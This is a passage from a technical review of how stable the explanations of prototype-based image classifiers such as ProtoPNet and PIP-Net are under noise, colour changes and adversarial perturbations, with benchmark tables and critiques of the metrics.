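| Property weakened | Score before | Score after | Local importance |
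|---|---|---|---|
| Hue | 6.5 | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| Shape | 6.5 | 5.5 | 1.0 |
| Contrast | 6.5 | 6.1 | 0.4 |
| Saturation | 6.5 | 6.2 | 0.3 |
| Texture | 6.5 | 6.6 | −0.1 |

Nauta, Jutte and colleagues call a property important if its value is above zero and unimportant if it is below. In this example the prototype depends mainly on hue, so a user could read the match as "a head of this colour" with some confidence. To describe a prototype in general, the researchers average its local values over all 5,994 training pictures to get a *global importance* for each of the five properties.

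### What the importance values revealed

The values often agreed with what a person would guess from the patch. But for some prototypes only shape or only texture was important, which a person could not tell by looking. Other prototypes were misleading. One patch looked red and another green, but hue was unimportant for both.

The green prototype came from the spotted catbird, and its important properties were texture, contrast and saturation. As a check, Nauta, Jutte and colleagues looked up which test pictures of *other* species matched it best. The birds in those pictures had dots that stood out strongly from their background, but they did not have green in common. This is good evidence because it does not depend on the altered pictures.

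Across all 2,000 prototypes, the median global importance was about zero for each of the five properties. The values varied little for contrast, saturation and texture, and much more for hue and shape. Nauta, Jutte and colleagues infer from the medians that ProtoPNet uses the five properties to a similar extent and that the five changes they made to the images are about equally strong.

This inference is doubtful because the average is taken over all 5,994 training pictures, and only about 30 of them show the prototype's own species. If reversing the hue lowered the score by 2.6 on each of those 30 pictures and had no effect on the rest, the global importance would be only 0.013. A median near zero may therefore mean only that most prototypes are absent from most pictures.

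The sign causes a more serious problem. Reversing the hue turns yellow birds blue, so a prototype that responds to blue could match them better afterwards. Suppose that such a prototype loses 2 points on each of its own 30 pictures and gains 0.1 on each of 1,000 pictures of yellowish birds. Its global importance for hue is then about −0.007, so the method labels hue unimportant even though the prototype responds to little else. Nauta, Jutte and colleagues show a blue-looking prototype with this label. The label may be correct, but checking it would require looking at the best-matching birds of other species, as with the catbird. A continuity test avoids the problem by measuring the size of the change regardless of its direction.

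The hue change also alters brightness. The yellow pixel in the example has a grey value of about 170 and its blue opposite about 70, so the score might fall because the plumage is darker. In *LucidPPN*, Pach, Lewandowska and colleagues (2024) rescale each pixel after rotating its hue to keep its apparent brightness the same. Nauta, Jutte and colleagues acknowledge that their changes can overlap, for example when removing noise slightly affects shape.

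The importance values come from scores alone, so they do not show when a match moves from the head to the belly if its score stays almost the same.

The study also found that 82 of the 2,000 prototypes were identical to another one. A further 194 of the 9,000 possible pairs within a species were so close in feature space that Nauta, Jutte and colleagues counted them as visually similar, and the two prototypes in each pair had nearly the same importance values. If two such prototypes swap places after a slight change to the image, a test that compares rankings may record a different top prototype even though the user sees practically the same patch.

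### When a fall in the score is a fault

A prototype that represents a red beak should no longer match when the beak turns blue. If its score stayed the same, either the network would be processing colour incorrectly or the prototype would not represent a *red* beak. A high importance value for hue therefore correctly describes this prototype, and a continuity test that penalised it would favour networks that are insensitive to colour.

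How much colour ought to matter depends on the classes. LucidPPN, the network that Pach and colleagues propose, has one branch that sees only a grey version of the picture and another that sees only coarse patches of colour. Adding the colour branch raised accuracy on CUB from 80.4% to 81.8%. On a dataset of car models it made no difference, since the same model comes in many colours. Pach and colleagues also rotated the hues of the CUB pictures by random amounts and measured accuracy again:

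| Network | Original pictures | Altered hue |
|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net | 83.9% | 53.0% |
| LucidPPN, grey branch alone | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| LucidPPN, both branches | 81.9% | 71.7% |

A hue change that preserves brightness leaves the grey picture unchanged, so it cannot affect the grey branch. PIP-Net's loss of 31 points is large compared with the small amount that colour adds to LucidPPN, but a wrong colour does more harm than a missing one. A birdwatcher who saw a bright blue cardinal would also hesitate, so some of that loss is a sensible response to misleading evidence.

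If a person cannot see the change in the picture, a fall in the score clearly counts as instability, whatever the prototype represents. A beak that looks as red as before should match a red-beak prototype about as well as before. If the change is visible, the fall is a fault only when the change affects a property that the prototype does not represent. For example, a prototype for the *shape* of a beak should keep its score when the beak turns blue.

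All five changes that Nauta, Jutte and colleagues made are easy to see, so their importance values measure the effect of visible changes. Scaling these values down would not predict the effect of a slightly different camera, because the similarity score falls steeply near a perfect match. A small effect at half a turn of the colour wheel also does not guarantee a small effect at a tenth of a turn.

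Tests with visible changes also need a standard for what a prototype represents, and that standard can't come only from the network's own behaviour. If a prototype represented whatever it responded to, every response would be meaningful and no visible change could reveal a fault. The standard could come from an expert's knowledge of which features identify the species, or from the description given to the user. For example, if a user is told that hue is unimportant for a prototype, but a moderate hue shift halves its score, a test can count that mismatch as a fault without settling what the prototype "really" means.

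Some prototypes have no single meaning against which to judge a change in their match score. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) describes a user study in which people decided whether a prototype's patches were inconsistent. If so, they sorted the patches into two concepts, and later judged whether each of the two new prototypes was more consistent than the old one. Before such a split, the prototype has only one score for both concepts, so a hue shift might lower that score rightly for one concept and wrongly for the other.

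There is also a case for counting visible changes more strictly, because an ordinary ProtoPNet explanation does not state which property matters, and users have to guess what the match is based on. Someone who thinks the woodpecker prototype represents a head *shape* will find the explanation arbitrary and unstable when the score drops sharply under warmer lighting, even if the prototype actually represents a red head. The catbird prototype could mislead in the opposite way, by keeping its score on a purple bird when the user believes it represents green.

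Importance values would help here, but Pach and colleagues object that a user told that "color is important" still doesn't know which colour. Their own display shows grey patches, a bar of matching colours and full-colour patches side by side. They showed 60 online workers the evidence for the two most probable species, without the scores, and asked which one the network had chosen. Workers who saw LucidPPN's explanations were right 67.9% of the time, compared with 60.0% for PIP-Net's and 50% for guessing. Separating colour from shape therefore made the network's choices somewhat easier to follow.

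## Noise tests that check where a prototype is found

Two benchmarks measure where in the picture a prototype finds its match, which importance values and accuracies leave out. In *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (2022, published at ICCV 2023), Huang, Xue and colleagues add noise to the whole picture and check whether each prototype still matches the same body parts. Sacha and colleagues alter only the pixels outside a prototype's rectangle, which should not affect the match. Neither benchmark changes brightness or colour, but their ways of comparing locations would also work for those changes.

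### From a location to a list of body parts

Huang and colleagues use the part positions in CUB to give each location a meaning. For one prototype and one picture, they

1. enlarge the similarity map to the size of the picture and find its highest point,
2. centre a box of 72 by 72 pixels on that point, and
3. note which of the 15 annotated body parts lie inside the box.

This gives a list of 15 ones and zeros. For the woodpecker's head prototype, the list might have ones for the beak, forehead, crown, right eye and throat, and zeros for everything else. Huang and colleagues then add noise to the picture, repeat the three steps and compare the lists. The prototype counts as stable on this picture only if the two lists are identical.

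They test each prototype on all the test pictures of its own species and average the results over all prototypes:

stability score = (1/M) · Σⱼ (sⱼ / nⱼ),

where M is the number of prototypes, nⱼ is the number of test pictures of prototype j's species, and sⱼ is the number of those pictures on which the list stays the same. If a species has 30 test pictures and the list survives the noise on 18 of them, the prototype contributes 0.6.

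A second measure, the *consistency score*, uses the same lists to compare different pictures of a species without adding noise. A prototype is consistent if the same body part lies inside its box in at least 80% of the pictures, and the score is the share of prototypes that pass. This differs from consistency in the Co-12 list, which concerns identical inputs. A prototype that matches the head in one photograph and the feet in the next is inconsistent, but it can still be stable if noise moves neither match.

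The random version of the test adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. How grainy this looks depends on the scale of the pixel values. If they run from 0 to 1, the typical change is 51 levels out of 255, which is heavy grain. If the noise is added to the rescaled values that networks pretrained on ImageNet usually receive, the typical change is only about 11 or 12 levels. Anyone repeating the test should state the scale, because only the milder noise comes close to a slight change.

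The adversarial version uses projected gradient descent to compute noise that disturbs the similarity map. Huang and colleagues describe the results as consistent with those for random noise. They presumably mean the comparison between networks, since crafted noise should lower the scores themselves.

### Near misses and empty lists

Requiring identical lists makes the test strict about small movements. If the strongest match moves to the neighbouring cell of a 7 by 7 grid, the box shifts by 32 pixels and about 44% of it covers a new area. The box may then lose the throat or gain the nape. The test counts this as a failure, just as it would count a jump to the tail, even though a user would still see a rectangle around the head.

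The test is also lenient when the box contains no annotated part either before or after the noise. Both lists then consist of zeros, so the prototype counts as perfectly stable even if it jumps from one patch of sky to another. Reporting how often both lists are all zeros would show how much this matters.

A further limit of the score as a measure of continuity is that it leaves out the strength of the match. A prototype may lose half its similarity score and still pass. The score also includes pictures on which the noise changes the predicted species, even though the explanation should change in those cases. It is best read together with the change in similarity scores and the share of predictions that stay the same.

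### How stable the networks were

Huang and colleagues tested five existing networks with five backbones. Three of the networks have not yet been described in this report. ProtoTree arranges its prototypes in a decision tree, Deformable ProtoPNet splits each prototype into pieces that can move relative to each other, and TesNet measures similarity with an inner product instead of a distance. The table gives the stability scores under random noise, in percent. The last two rows show the researchers' own revision of ProtoPNet, first without and then with the two modules they propose.

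| Network | ResNet-34 | ResNet-152 | VGG-19 | DenseNet-121 | DenseNet-161 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 21.6 | 23.2 | 19.8 | 24.4 | 28.9 |
| ProtoPNet | 53.8 | 56.7 | 60.4 | 58.9 | 58.2 |
| ProtoPool | 57.6 | 58.4 | 62.7 | 55.3 | 61.2 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 57.0 | 53.5 | 61.5 | 64.7 | 63.9 |
| TesNet | 65.4 | 60.0 | 58.2 | 66.1 | 67.5 |
| Revised ProtoPNet | 66.3 | 65.7 | 56.9 | 59.1 | 61.5 |
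| Revised ProtoPNet with both modules | 72.1 | 70.8 | 63.5 | 67.6 | 71.8 |

For ProtoPNet, the list of parts changed in 40% to 46% of the cases. That is a lot for a network that explains its decisions by pointing at parts, even if some of these cases are near misses. The networks' ranking depends on the backbone. TesNet beats ProtoPNet by almost 12 points with ResNet-34 but falls behind it with VGG-19.

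One possible reason for ProtoTree's low scores is that a prototype in a decision tree can guide the decision by being absent. The similarity map of an absent prototype has no clear peak, so noise easily moves the maximum from one weak match to another. This shift hardly matters to a user, who learns only that the part is missing.

ProtoPNet's consistency scores, 15.1% to 31.6%, were much lower than its stability scores. The two are not directly comparable, because consistency is the share of prototypes that pass a threshold, while stability is an average over pictures. Still, most of ProtoPNet's prototypes did not reliably represent one body part, so a stable location in a single picture is not evidence that the prototype has a stable meaning.

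### Two modules for steadier locations

Huang and colleagues trace the instability to two sources and propose a module for each. One source is that deep layers lose information about where things are in the image. Shallow layers keep it because each of their values depends on only a small area of the image. The *shallow-deep feature alignment* module compares every cell of the feature map with every other cell, once using shallow features and once using deep ones. During training, it adds a penalty when two cells are similar in one layer but different in the other, unless the two cosine similarities differ by 0.1 or less.

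The other source is competition between species. Chipping sparrows and field sparrows have almost the same wing. In an ordinary ProtoPNet, a chipping sparrow's wing prototype counts against the field sparrow, so training reduces the prototype's response to the field sparrow's wing. The *score aggregation* module removes these links between prototypes and other species. Each species' total score depends only on its own prototypes, with positive weights that add up to 1.

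With ResNet-34, the complete network scores 18.3 points higher than ProtoPNet, but the modules add only 5.8 of those points. The other 12.5 come from revising ProtoPNet to use TesNet's inner product, a penalty that keeps the prototypes of a species different from each other, and new training settings. With DenseNet-161, the modules add 10.3 points and the revision only 3.3. With VGG-19, the revision alone lowers stability by 3.5 points. The modules help on all five backbones, but the effect of the other changes varies.

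Tan, Zhou and Chen (2024) reached similar or higher stability in *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* without training any prototypes. They take an ordinary trained classifier and split the weights for each species into three vectors that serve as prototypes. The three vectors add up to the original weights, so the classifier's answers do not change. The stability scores were between 76.0% and 82.8% on four of the backbones, but 56.9% on VGG-19, which is below ProtoPNet. This suggests that an ordinary network's features can support fairly stable locations, and that some of ProtoPNet's instability may come from the way it learns and matches prototypes. However, the stability score tracks only the point where a prototype matches best, while their classifier uses the average match over the whole picture.

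### OPAL: fixed directions instead of learned prototypes

*OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) applies the stability score to a network that fixes its prototypes before training starts. Each species has five prototypes, which are directions in feature space at right angles to each other and to those of every other species. Training only teaches the backbone to align its features with these directions. At each location in the image, the prototypes receive shares that add up to 1, so a patch that strongly supports one prototype can't strongly support another. The network then keeps each prototype's largest share across all locations.

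OPAL scored 75.9% on stability, compared with 56.7% for ProtoPNet, and 50.5% on consistency, compared with 28.3%. Part of the gap may be due to the backbone. The ProtoPNet figures are Huang and colleagues' results for ResNet-152, whereas OPAL's main results come from ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer design. Changing the backbone moved Deformable ProtoPNet's stability by up to 11 points in the earlier table, and this comparison doesn't include a test of ProtoPNet on ConvNeXt-Tiny.

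A second experiment by Carretero and colleagues is more informative because it changes only OPAL itself. Removing the competition between prototypes and replacing the largest shares with averages reduced accuracy only from 85.6% to 85.0%, but reduced stability from 75.9% to 65.1% and consistency from 50.5% to 40.3%. Huang and colleagues had found that more accurate networks were generally more stable. Accuracy is still a poor substitute for measuring stability, since these two versions of OPAL were almost equally accurate but differed by more than ten points in stability.

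PIP-Net had the highest stability (89.7%, with 49.8% consistency) and LucidPPN had the highest consistency (71.2%, with 66.3% stability), so OPAL led on neither measure. LucidPPN's training uses part outlines from another model, which probably helps its prototypes stay on one body part across pictures but does not make them equally resistant to noise.

### Changing only what lies outside the rectangle

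Sacha and colleagues have a different concern, that users who see a rectangle assume the evidence lies inside it. But each cell of the feature map has a *receptive field*, the region of the picture that can influence its numbers, and this region is usually much larger than the rectangle. A layer that combines each value with its immediate neighbours covers 3 by 3 pixels. A second such layer extends this to 5 by 5 and a third to 7 by 7, and layers that shrink the grid make the region grow faster. After dozens of layers, a cell that seems to represent the beak may also depend on the branch below the bird.

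For each CUB test picture, Sacha and colleagues take the prototype with the highest score and draw the smallest rectangle around the top 10% of its similarity map. They then alter the pixels outside the rectangle to lower the prototype's score, using projected gradient descent rather than random noise. The descent takes 40 steps of at most 0.01 each, and each pixel value can change by at most 0.4 in total. That limit equals 102 levels out of 255 if the values run from 0 to 1, or about 23 levels if they are rescaled in the usual way. Both are well above the 8 levels in the crafted noise of 2021.

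If the match depended only on the pixels inside the rectangle, nothing would change. Four measures record what does change:

- *Location change* is 1 minus the overlap of the old and new rectangles, where the overlap is their shared area divided by the total area that they cover together.
- *Activation change* is the relative fall in the similarity score. If the woodpecker's head drops from 6.5 to 5.2, the change is 20%.
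- *Rank change* is the increase in the number of prototypes from other species that score higher than this one.
- *Accuracy change* is the fall in accuracy, in percentage points.

These are the results for networks with ordinary training and a ResNet-34 backbone, averaged over three training runs:

| Network | Location change | Activation change | Rank change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
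| ProtoPNet | 24.0% | 23.7% | 13.5 | 76.4% | 68.2% |
| TesNet | 16.0% | 3.4% | 2.9 | 81.6% | 75.8% |
| ProtoPool | 31.8% | 11.2% | 4.5 | 80.8% | 76.0% |
| ProtoTree | 27.7% | 6.5% | 12.7 | 82.5% | 70.4% |

In ProtoPNet, changing pixels outside the explanation's rectangle could lower the top prototype's score by almost a quarter. The explanation is incomplete even when the rectangle stays in place, because it leaves out the surroundings that contributed to the match.

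An average location change of 24% is hard to interpret by itself. If every rectangle were a square 60 pixels wide, shifting each one by 8 pixels would produce it, and users would barely notice. The same average would result if 24% of the rectangles jumped to a completely different place and the others did not move. The part lists of Huang and colleagues would help to separate these cases, at least on CUB.

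The activation changes are not fully comparable between networks either, because the networks convert distances into scores differently. If the squared distance between a patch and a prototype rises from 0.01 to 0.02, ProtoPNet's logarithmic score falls from 4.61 to 3.93, a loss of 15%. A score based on the inner product of two vectors of length 1 falls from 0.995 to 0.990, a loss of 0.5%. Sacha and colleagues suspect that the inner product is the main reason for TesNet's good results, since removing TesNet's special training penalties made little difference. Part of that advantage may come from the scale of the scores rather than from steadier features. TesNet's smaller location change is better evidence of stability, because it doesn't depend on the size of the scores.

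Stability also depended on the backbone. With VGG-16, ProtoPNet's activation change was only 7.0% and its rank change was 1.2. Sacha and colleagues attribute the improvement to VGG's narrower receptive field. However, the VGG-16 version was less accurate on unaltered pictures, classifying 71.0% correctly, compared with 76.4% for ResNet-34.

### Training the network to ignore the surroundings

To reduce this dependence, Sacha and colleagues pass each training picture through the network twice. After the first pass, they choose a random prototype of the correct species and black out everything except the area it matches most strongly. The second pass produces a similarity map for the remaining fragment, and an *alignment loss* penalises the difference between the two maps, so the network learns to find the same match without the surroundings.

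They combine this with an augmentation that covers parts of the training pictures. Half of the pictures get one to six rectangles at random positions, with sides between 10% and 50% of the picture's width or height. Some rectangles replace the part of the picture beneath them with grey or with random noise, and others add noise on top of it.

| ProtoPNet on CUB | Location change | Activation change | Rank change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
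|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 24.0% | 23.7% | 13.5 | 76.4% | 68.2% |
| Masking only | 16.7% | 5.0% | 1.8 | 78.6% | 77.0% |
| Masking and strong alignment loss | 8.5% | 1.7% | 1.6 | 76.5% | 74.0% |

Masking alone produced most of the improvement in activation and rank, and it raised accuracy on unaltered images by 2.2 points. This experiment gives stronger evidence for augmentation than the 2021 JPEG experiment because it measures explanations over the whole test set and compares networks that differ only in their training. Adding the alignment loss made the locations more stable still, but it lengthened training by about 40% and eliminated the accuracy gain.

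Masking did not help on every dataset. On pictures of car models, ProtoPNet's activation change was 28.4% with ordinary training and 28.3% with masking. Adding the strong alignment loss reduced it to 1.3% and cut location change from 35.3% to 12.5%, with practically no loss of accuracy. Results also depended on the network. Masking alone cut TesNet's activation change on CUB from 3.4% to 0.1%, but even the best combination lowered ProtoPool's location change only from 31.8% to 30.0%.

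The training closely resembles the test, since both change only what surrounds the matched area. A network could learn to ignore the surroundings and still lose the match when the whole picture becomes darker, because that also changes the pixels inside the matched area. Sacha and colleagues did not test this, so their results support masking as a remedy for background influence but not for changes in lighting.

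### ProtoQuant, and why one measure is not enough

*ProtoQuant* applies the same benchmark to a network whose pretrained backbone stays unchanged. Training begins by building a *codebook*, a fixed set of typical feature vectors. It matches each cell of a training picture's feature map to the most similar vector in the codebook and moves that vector slightly towards the cell. The network then learns only how much each entry counts for each species. For a new picture, it compares every cell with all the entries, turns the similarities into shares that add up to 1, and keeps each entry's largest share.

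With a ConvNeXt-Tiny backbone, ProtoQuant had a rank change of 0.34, compared with 13.5 for ProtoPNet, and its accuracy fell only from 87.92% to 86.19%. The ProtoPNet figure is Sacha and colleagues' result for ResNet-34, so the comparison mixes the effect of the codebook with that of a newer backbone. *ProtoQuant* attributes part of the result to the pretrained backbone's ability to filter out background noise. Testing ProtoPNet on the same backbone would show how much the codebook adds. The definition of rank change also needs adapting, because species share codebook entries and there is no obvious set "from other species".

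Activation change depended strongly on the backbone, at 6.80% with ConvNeXt-Tiny and 0.07% with DeiT-Small, a vision transformer. Such values can look small when activations are shares that add up to 1. For example, a patch might have a similarity of 0.9 to one entry and 0.5 to the only other entry that noticeably affects the shares, and the network might multiply both by 10 before computing the shares. If the first similarity falls to 0.8, a loss of 11%, the entry's share falls from 98.2% to 95.3%, a loss of only 3%. Location change with DeiT-Small was 20.30%, not much better than ProtoPNet's 24.0%, so the small activation change does not mean that the user would see a stable explanation.

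InfoDisent, another network that keeps its backbone unchanged, has the most uneven results in *ProtoQuant*'s comparison:

| Network | Location change | Activation change | Rank change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoQuant, ConvNeXt-Tiny | 11.72% | 6.80% | 0.34 | 87.92% | 86.19% |
| ProtoQuant, DeiT-Small | 20.30% | 0.07% | 0.23 | 85.21% | 84.86% |
| InfoDisent | 0.37% | 0.11% | 13.66 | 83.66% | 67.21% |

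InfoDisent is almost perfectly stable when judged by location and activation, but on average nearly 14 prototypes from other species overtook its top prototype, and its accuracy fell by more than 16 points. A prototype can keep its score and location while others rise above it. For example, if a head prototype stays at 0.90 while 14 others climb from 0.85 to 0.91, its row in the explanation looks the same, but it is no longer the main reason for the answer.

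The two small values may also be a unit error. If they are fractions, 0.37 and 0.11 would mean a location change of 37% and an activation change of 11%, which would be ordinary for this benchmark. Activation change would still be misleading by itself, because ProtoPool's was also about 11% but its accuracy fell by less than 5 points.

*ProtoQuant*'s row for ProtoTree contains a clearer error, since it repeats ProtoPNet's numbers for everything except location. In Sacha and colleagues' original measurements, given earlier, ProtoTree's score fell much less than ProtoPNet's, and its accuracy fell more.

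### ProtoScore: the distance between nearest prototypes

A third kind of noise test does without locations. Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *From Confusion to Clarity*, present ProtoScore, a set of measures for networks whose prototypes represent whole inputs and not parts. The explanation of an input is then simply the prototype nearest to it in feature space. To measure continuity, they add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 5% of the average range of the data, find the nearest prototype again, and compute

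continuity = exp(−average distance between the old and the new nearest prototype).

If every input keeps its nearest prototype, all the distances are zero and the score is 1. If 10% of the inputs switch to a prototype 2 units away, the average distance is 0.2 and the score is 0.82. A switch to a very similar prototype lowers the score only slightly, which is sensible because the user would see almost the same example. The part lists of Huang and colleagues do not separate small changes from large ones in this way.

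However, the score depends on the scale of the feature space. A network whose features and prototypes were all half as large would make the same switches but score 0.90. Scores from different networks are comparable only if their feature spaces have a similar scale. The measure also can't detect when an input moves far away from its nearest prototype but that prototype remains the nearest, even though the match has become much weaker.

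Monke and colleagues demonstrate ProtoScore on time series, including heartbeats, sensor readings from chip production and the changing brightness of stars. On the heartbeat data, one method scored between 0.97 and 1.00 for continuity and another between 0.83 and 1.00, depending on the training run. Each model has only four prototypes, so an input has few others to switch to, and high scores are easier to reach than with ProtoPNet's 2,000. Monke and colleagues expect their measures to work for images too, but a part-prototype network would need a different version, because its explanation combines many matches and a measure based on the single nearest prototype would ignore most of them.

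## PIP-Net: training prototypes to agree across augmented views

ProtoPNet's training objective has no term for stable explanations, so whatever stability the noise tests found in it was a by-product. *PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) includes a term that penalises the model when two altered copies of the same picture match different prototypes. The researchers introduced this term mainly to obtain prototypes that make sense to people, but it also trains directly for continuity.

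### What ordinary augmentation leaves open

Ordinary augmentation changes the pixels of a training picture and keeps its label. If the network misclassifies a darkened woodpecker as a flicker, the classification loss penalises the error, and over many pictures the predicted class becomes less sensitive to darkness. But this loss depends only on the class totals. If the woodpecker's head and wing swap scores in the darkened copy and every total stays the same, the loss is identical for both pictures, so it does not bring their explanations closer together. ProtoPNet's cluster term doesn't help much either, because any prototype of the right species can satisfy it.

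Ordinary augmentation can still make explanations more stable indirectly. When Sacha and colleagues masked parts of the training pictures, the top prototype's score became much more stable, although no term in that version compared explanations. It is uncertain how far such side effects extend. *PICA-WAM* (2026) tests this in a model that controls a robot, pairing each normal view of a simulated scene with an altered view of it. For kinds of change not seen in training, such as different lighting, layers 21 to 25 of the video part trained with augmentation alone kept 84% of the sensitivity they had without it. A robot's video model is very different from a bird classifier, but the result shows that training on altered pictures can leave much of a network's internal sensitivity in place.

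### How PIP-Net reaches a decision

PIP-Net has no separate prototype vectors. Instead, each number in a cell of the feature map belongs to one prototype. The ConvNeXt-tiny backbone produces 768 numbers per cell and therefore allows up to 768 prototypes, while ResNet-50 allows up to 2,048. The network processes a photograph in four steps:

1. The backbone computes a feature map of 26 by 26 cells, or 28 by 28 with ResNet-50. Each cell still corresponds to a patch of 32 by 32 pixels, as in ProtoPNet, but neighbouring patches now overlap.
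2. In each cell, a softmax turns the numbers into shares that add up to 1. A share of 0.9 means that the network assigns the patch almost entirely to that prototype.
3. The shares of one prototype across all cells form its similarity map, and the largest of them is its similarity score.
4. The classifier multiplies each score by a weight of zero or more and adds up the results for each species.

Species can share prototypes. If a picture contains no relevant prototype, every class total stays near zero and the network can abstain. Nauta and colleagues tested this with a network for cat and dog breeds. When they set the thresholds so that the network accepted 95% of the pet pictures, it accepted 12.9% of the bird pictures but 0.9% of the car pictures.

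PIP-Net is trained differently from older networks because those can learn prototypes with mixed meanings. In the paper's clip-art example, pictures in one class show a sun or a dog, and pictures in the other show neither. A ProtoPNet could learn a single prototype for both the sun and the dog, since both indicate the same class. A user might then see a sun matched to a dog. PIP-Net therefore learns its prototypes from the pictures alone before it uses any labels.

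### Two views of the same picture

According to *Supplementary material for PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023), the software first shears, rotates or shifts the training picture. It then makes two copies of the result, called *views*, and changes the appearance of each separately, for example its brightness, sharpness, hue or contrast. Both steps use TrivialAugment, which applies one randomly chosen change to a picture. One view might therefore be darker and the other higher in contrast, but a bird's beak is in the same place in both because they share the geometric change.

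Each view also gets its own random crop, which keeps 95% to 100% of the picture. If the 95% refers to the side length, the content at a given position can be offset by up to about 12 pixels between the two views after resizing. This is just over a third of a patch's width, so the two patches still show mostly the same thing.

Nauta and colleagues choose changes that leave the two views looking similar to people. Human judgement affects training only through this choice, so Nauta and Seifert describe its influence as indirect.

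### The alignment loss

The *alignment loss* compares the two views cell by cell:

alignment loss = −(1/HW) · Σ log(z′ · z″),

where H and W are the height and width of the grid, z′ and z″ are the lists of shares at the same location in the two views, and the sum runs over all locations. The dot product multiplies the two shares of each prototype and adds up the results. Suppose only two prototypes compete for a patch, with shares of (0.9, 0.1) in one view and (0.8, 0.2) in the other. The dot product is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, and this location's loss is −log 0.74 = 0.30.

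| Shares in one view | Shares in the other | Dot product | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.18 | 1.71 |

Two views that agree exactly on (0.5, 0.5) have a higher loss than two that differ slightly but both clearly favour the same prototype. The loss therefore depends on both continuity and how strongly each patch favours a single prototype. Nauta and colleagues intended it to push patches towards one prototype, because users can interpret "present" or "absent" more easily than "half present".

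Clear assignments are also harder to disturb. Suppose a change in lighting reduces the leading prototype's advantage by 1 before the softmax. With two prototypes, a share of 0.99 falls only to 0.97, while a share of 0.60 falls to 0.36. In ProtoPNet, the closest matches tend to lose the most from a small shift in the features, whereas in PIP-Net they lose the least. However, a larger shift can reassign a patch almost completely to another prototype, replacing one row of the explanation with another.

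Because the loss compares the views cell by cell, it also rises when a match fades on the head and appears on the belly, even if the prototype's highest share stays the same. But it can't prevent a jump between two places that match almost equally well.

### Keeping all the prototypes in use

The easiest way to reduce the alignment loss to zero would be to assign every patch of every picture to the same prototype. The explanations would be perfectly stable and useless. *What Do You See in Common?* (2024), which reuses PIP-Net's losses to search for traits that related species share, gives the same reason for adding a second term, the *tanh loss*:

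tanh loss = −(1/D) · Σ log(tanh(total score of prototype d) + ε).

Here the sum runs over all D prototypes, and ε is a small number that avoids the logarithm of zero. The total score adds up one prototype's similarity scores over a batch, the group of pictures the network processes together. The tanh function rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so a prototype with a total of 0.1 contributes about 2.31 to the sum, one with a total of 1 contributes 0.27, and one with a total of 3 contributes almost nothing. This loss term pushes every prototype to appear at least once per batch without requiring all of them to be equally common, since sky, for example, appears in more bird photographs than any particular crest.

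The tanh loss prevents complete collapse but not near-collapse. A batch of 64 images has 43,264 locations on the 26 by 26 grid. If just 768 of these, fewer than 2%, were each assigned to a different prototype, every prototype would have a total of at least 1, and nearly all the other locations could still be assigned to a single prototype. The pretrained backbone and the need to distinguish the classes presumably make this less likely.

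Training has two phases. Pretraining lasts 10 passes through the training images, uses no labels, and minimises only the alignment and tanh losses. Nauta and colleagues gradually increase the weight of the alignment loss because the network might otherwise start by giving every patch the same assignment. The main training adds the classification loss and lasts another 60 passes. Only the classifier's weights change during the first three of those passes.

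The alignment loss stays active throughout the main training, with a weight of 5 against 2 for each of the other two losses. This discourages the network from giving up agreement between views to separate the species. The classification loss covers both views, so PIP-Net is also trained with ordinary data augmentation. The main training also reduces most of the classifier's weights to zero, which keeps the explanations short.

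### Accuracy, size and purity

Nauta and colleagues compared PIP-Net with earlier networks on CUB. *Purity* in this table measures how often a prototype's ten best-matching patches contain the centre of the same body part:

| Network | Accuracy | Prototypes in the network | Prototypes used for one picture | Purity on test pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net, ConvNeXt-tiny | 84.3% | 495 | 10 | 0.93 |
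| PIP-Net, ResNet-50 | 82.0% | 731 | 12 | 0.65 |
| ProtoPNet | 79.2% | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0.46 |
| ProtoTree | 82.2% | 202 | 8.3 | 0.14 |
| ProtoPShare | 74.7% | 400 | 400 | 0.43 |
| ProtoPool | 85.5% | 202 | 202 | 0.36 |

The ConvNeXt version uses ten prototypes for an average picture, and only four of them count towards the predicted species. A user can check four matches but could hardly check 2,000.

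PIP-Net's purity of 0.93 depends heavily on its backbone. The older networks in the comparison use ResNet, and when PIP-Net does too, its purity falls to 0.65, compared with 0.46 for ProtoPNet. Purity can also undervalue a prototype that represents something sensible other than a body part, such as "anything bright blue".

Nauta and colleagues also measured purity directly after pretraining. It was 0.60 with ConvNeXt but only 0.29 with ResNet, which is below ProtoPNet's 0.46. Agreement between views is evidently not enough to tie each prototype to one body part, and the main training with labels made a large difference. They report no experiment that removes the alignment loss or changes the augmentations, so we can't tell how much either contributes to the final result.

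The PIP-Net paper does not measure stability under perturbation. Purity, like the consistency score of Huang and colleagues, compares different images, not altered copies of the same image. Nauta and Seifert's statement that PIP-Net incorporates continuity during training describes its objective, not a test result.

Later studies tested PIP-Net's stability, including the QuanProto evaluation by Schlinge and colleagues. PIP-Net had the highest stability score in the Gaussian noise test, and Carretero and colleagues suggest that its pretraining and additional losses may be the reason. This is plausible, but nobody has isolated their effect. The published description of PIP-Net's augmentations doesn't mention noise, so the stability must come from something broader than training on noisy images, which might be the clear assignments or the ConvNeXt backbone.

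### Matching the augmentations to the application

Nauta and Seifert recommend training with the variations likely to occur in the intended use. For a hospital with several slide scanners, that would mean differences in colour, contrast and sharpness like those between the scanners. For an app that receives photographs from many phones, it would include compression.

Nauta and Seifert also suggest, without testing it, that PIP-Net's augmentations could include the noise and compression from the 2021 ProtoPNet experiments. Neither moves anything in the picture, so the alignment loss would work unchanged. However, the software would have to apply them separately to each view, because if both views had the same compression, the loss would never compare a compressed patch with an uncompressed one.

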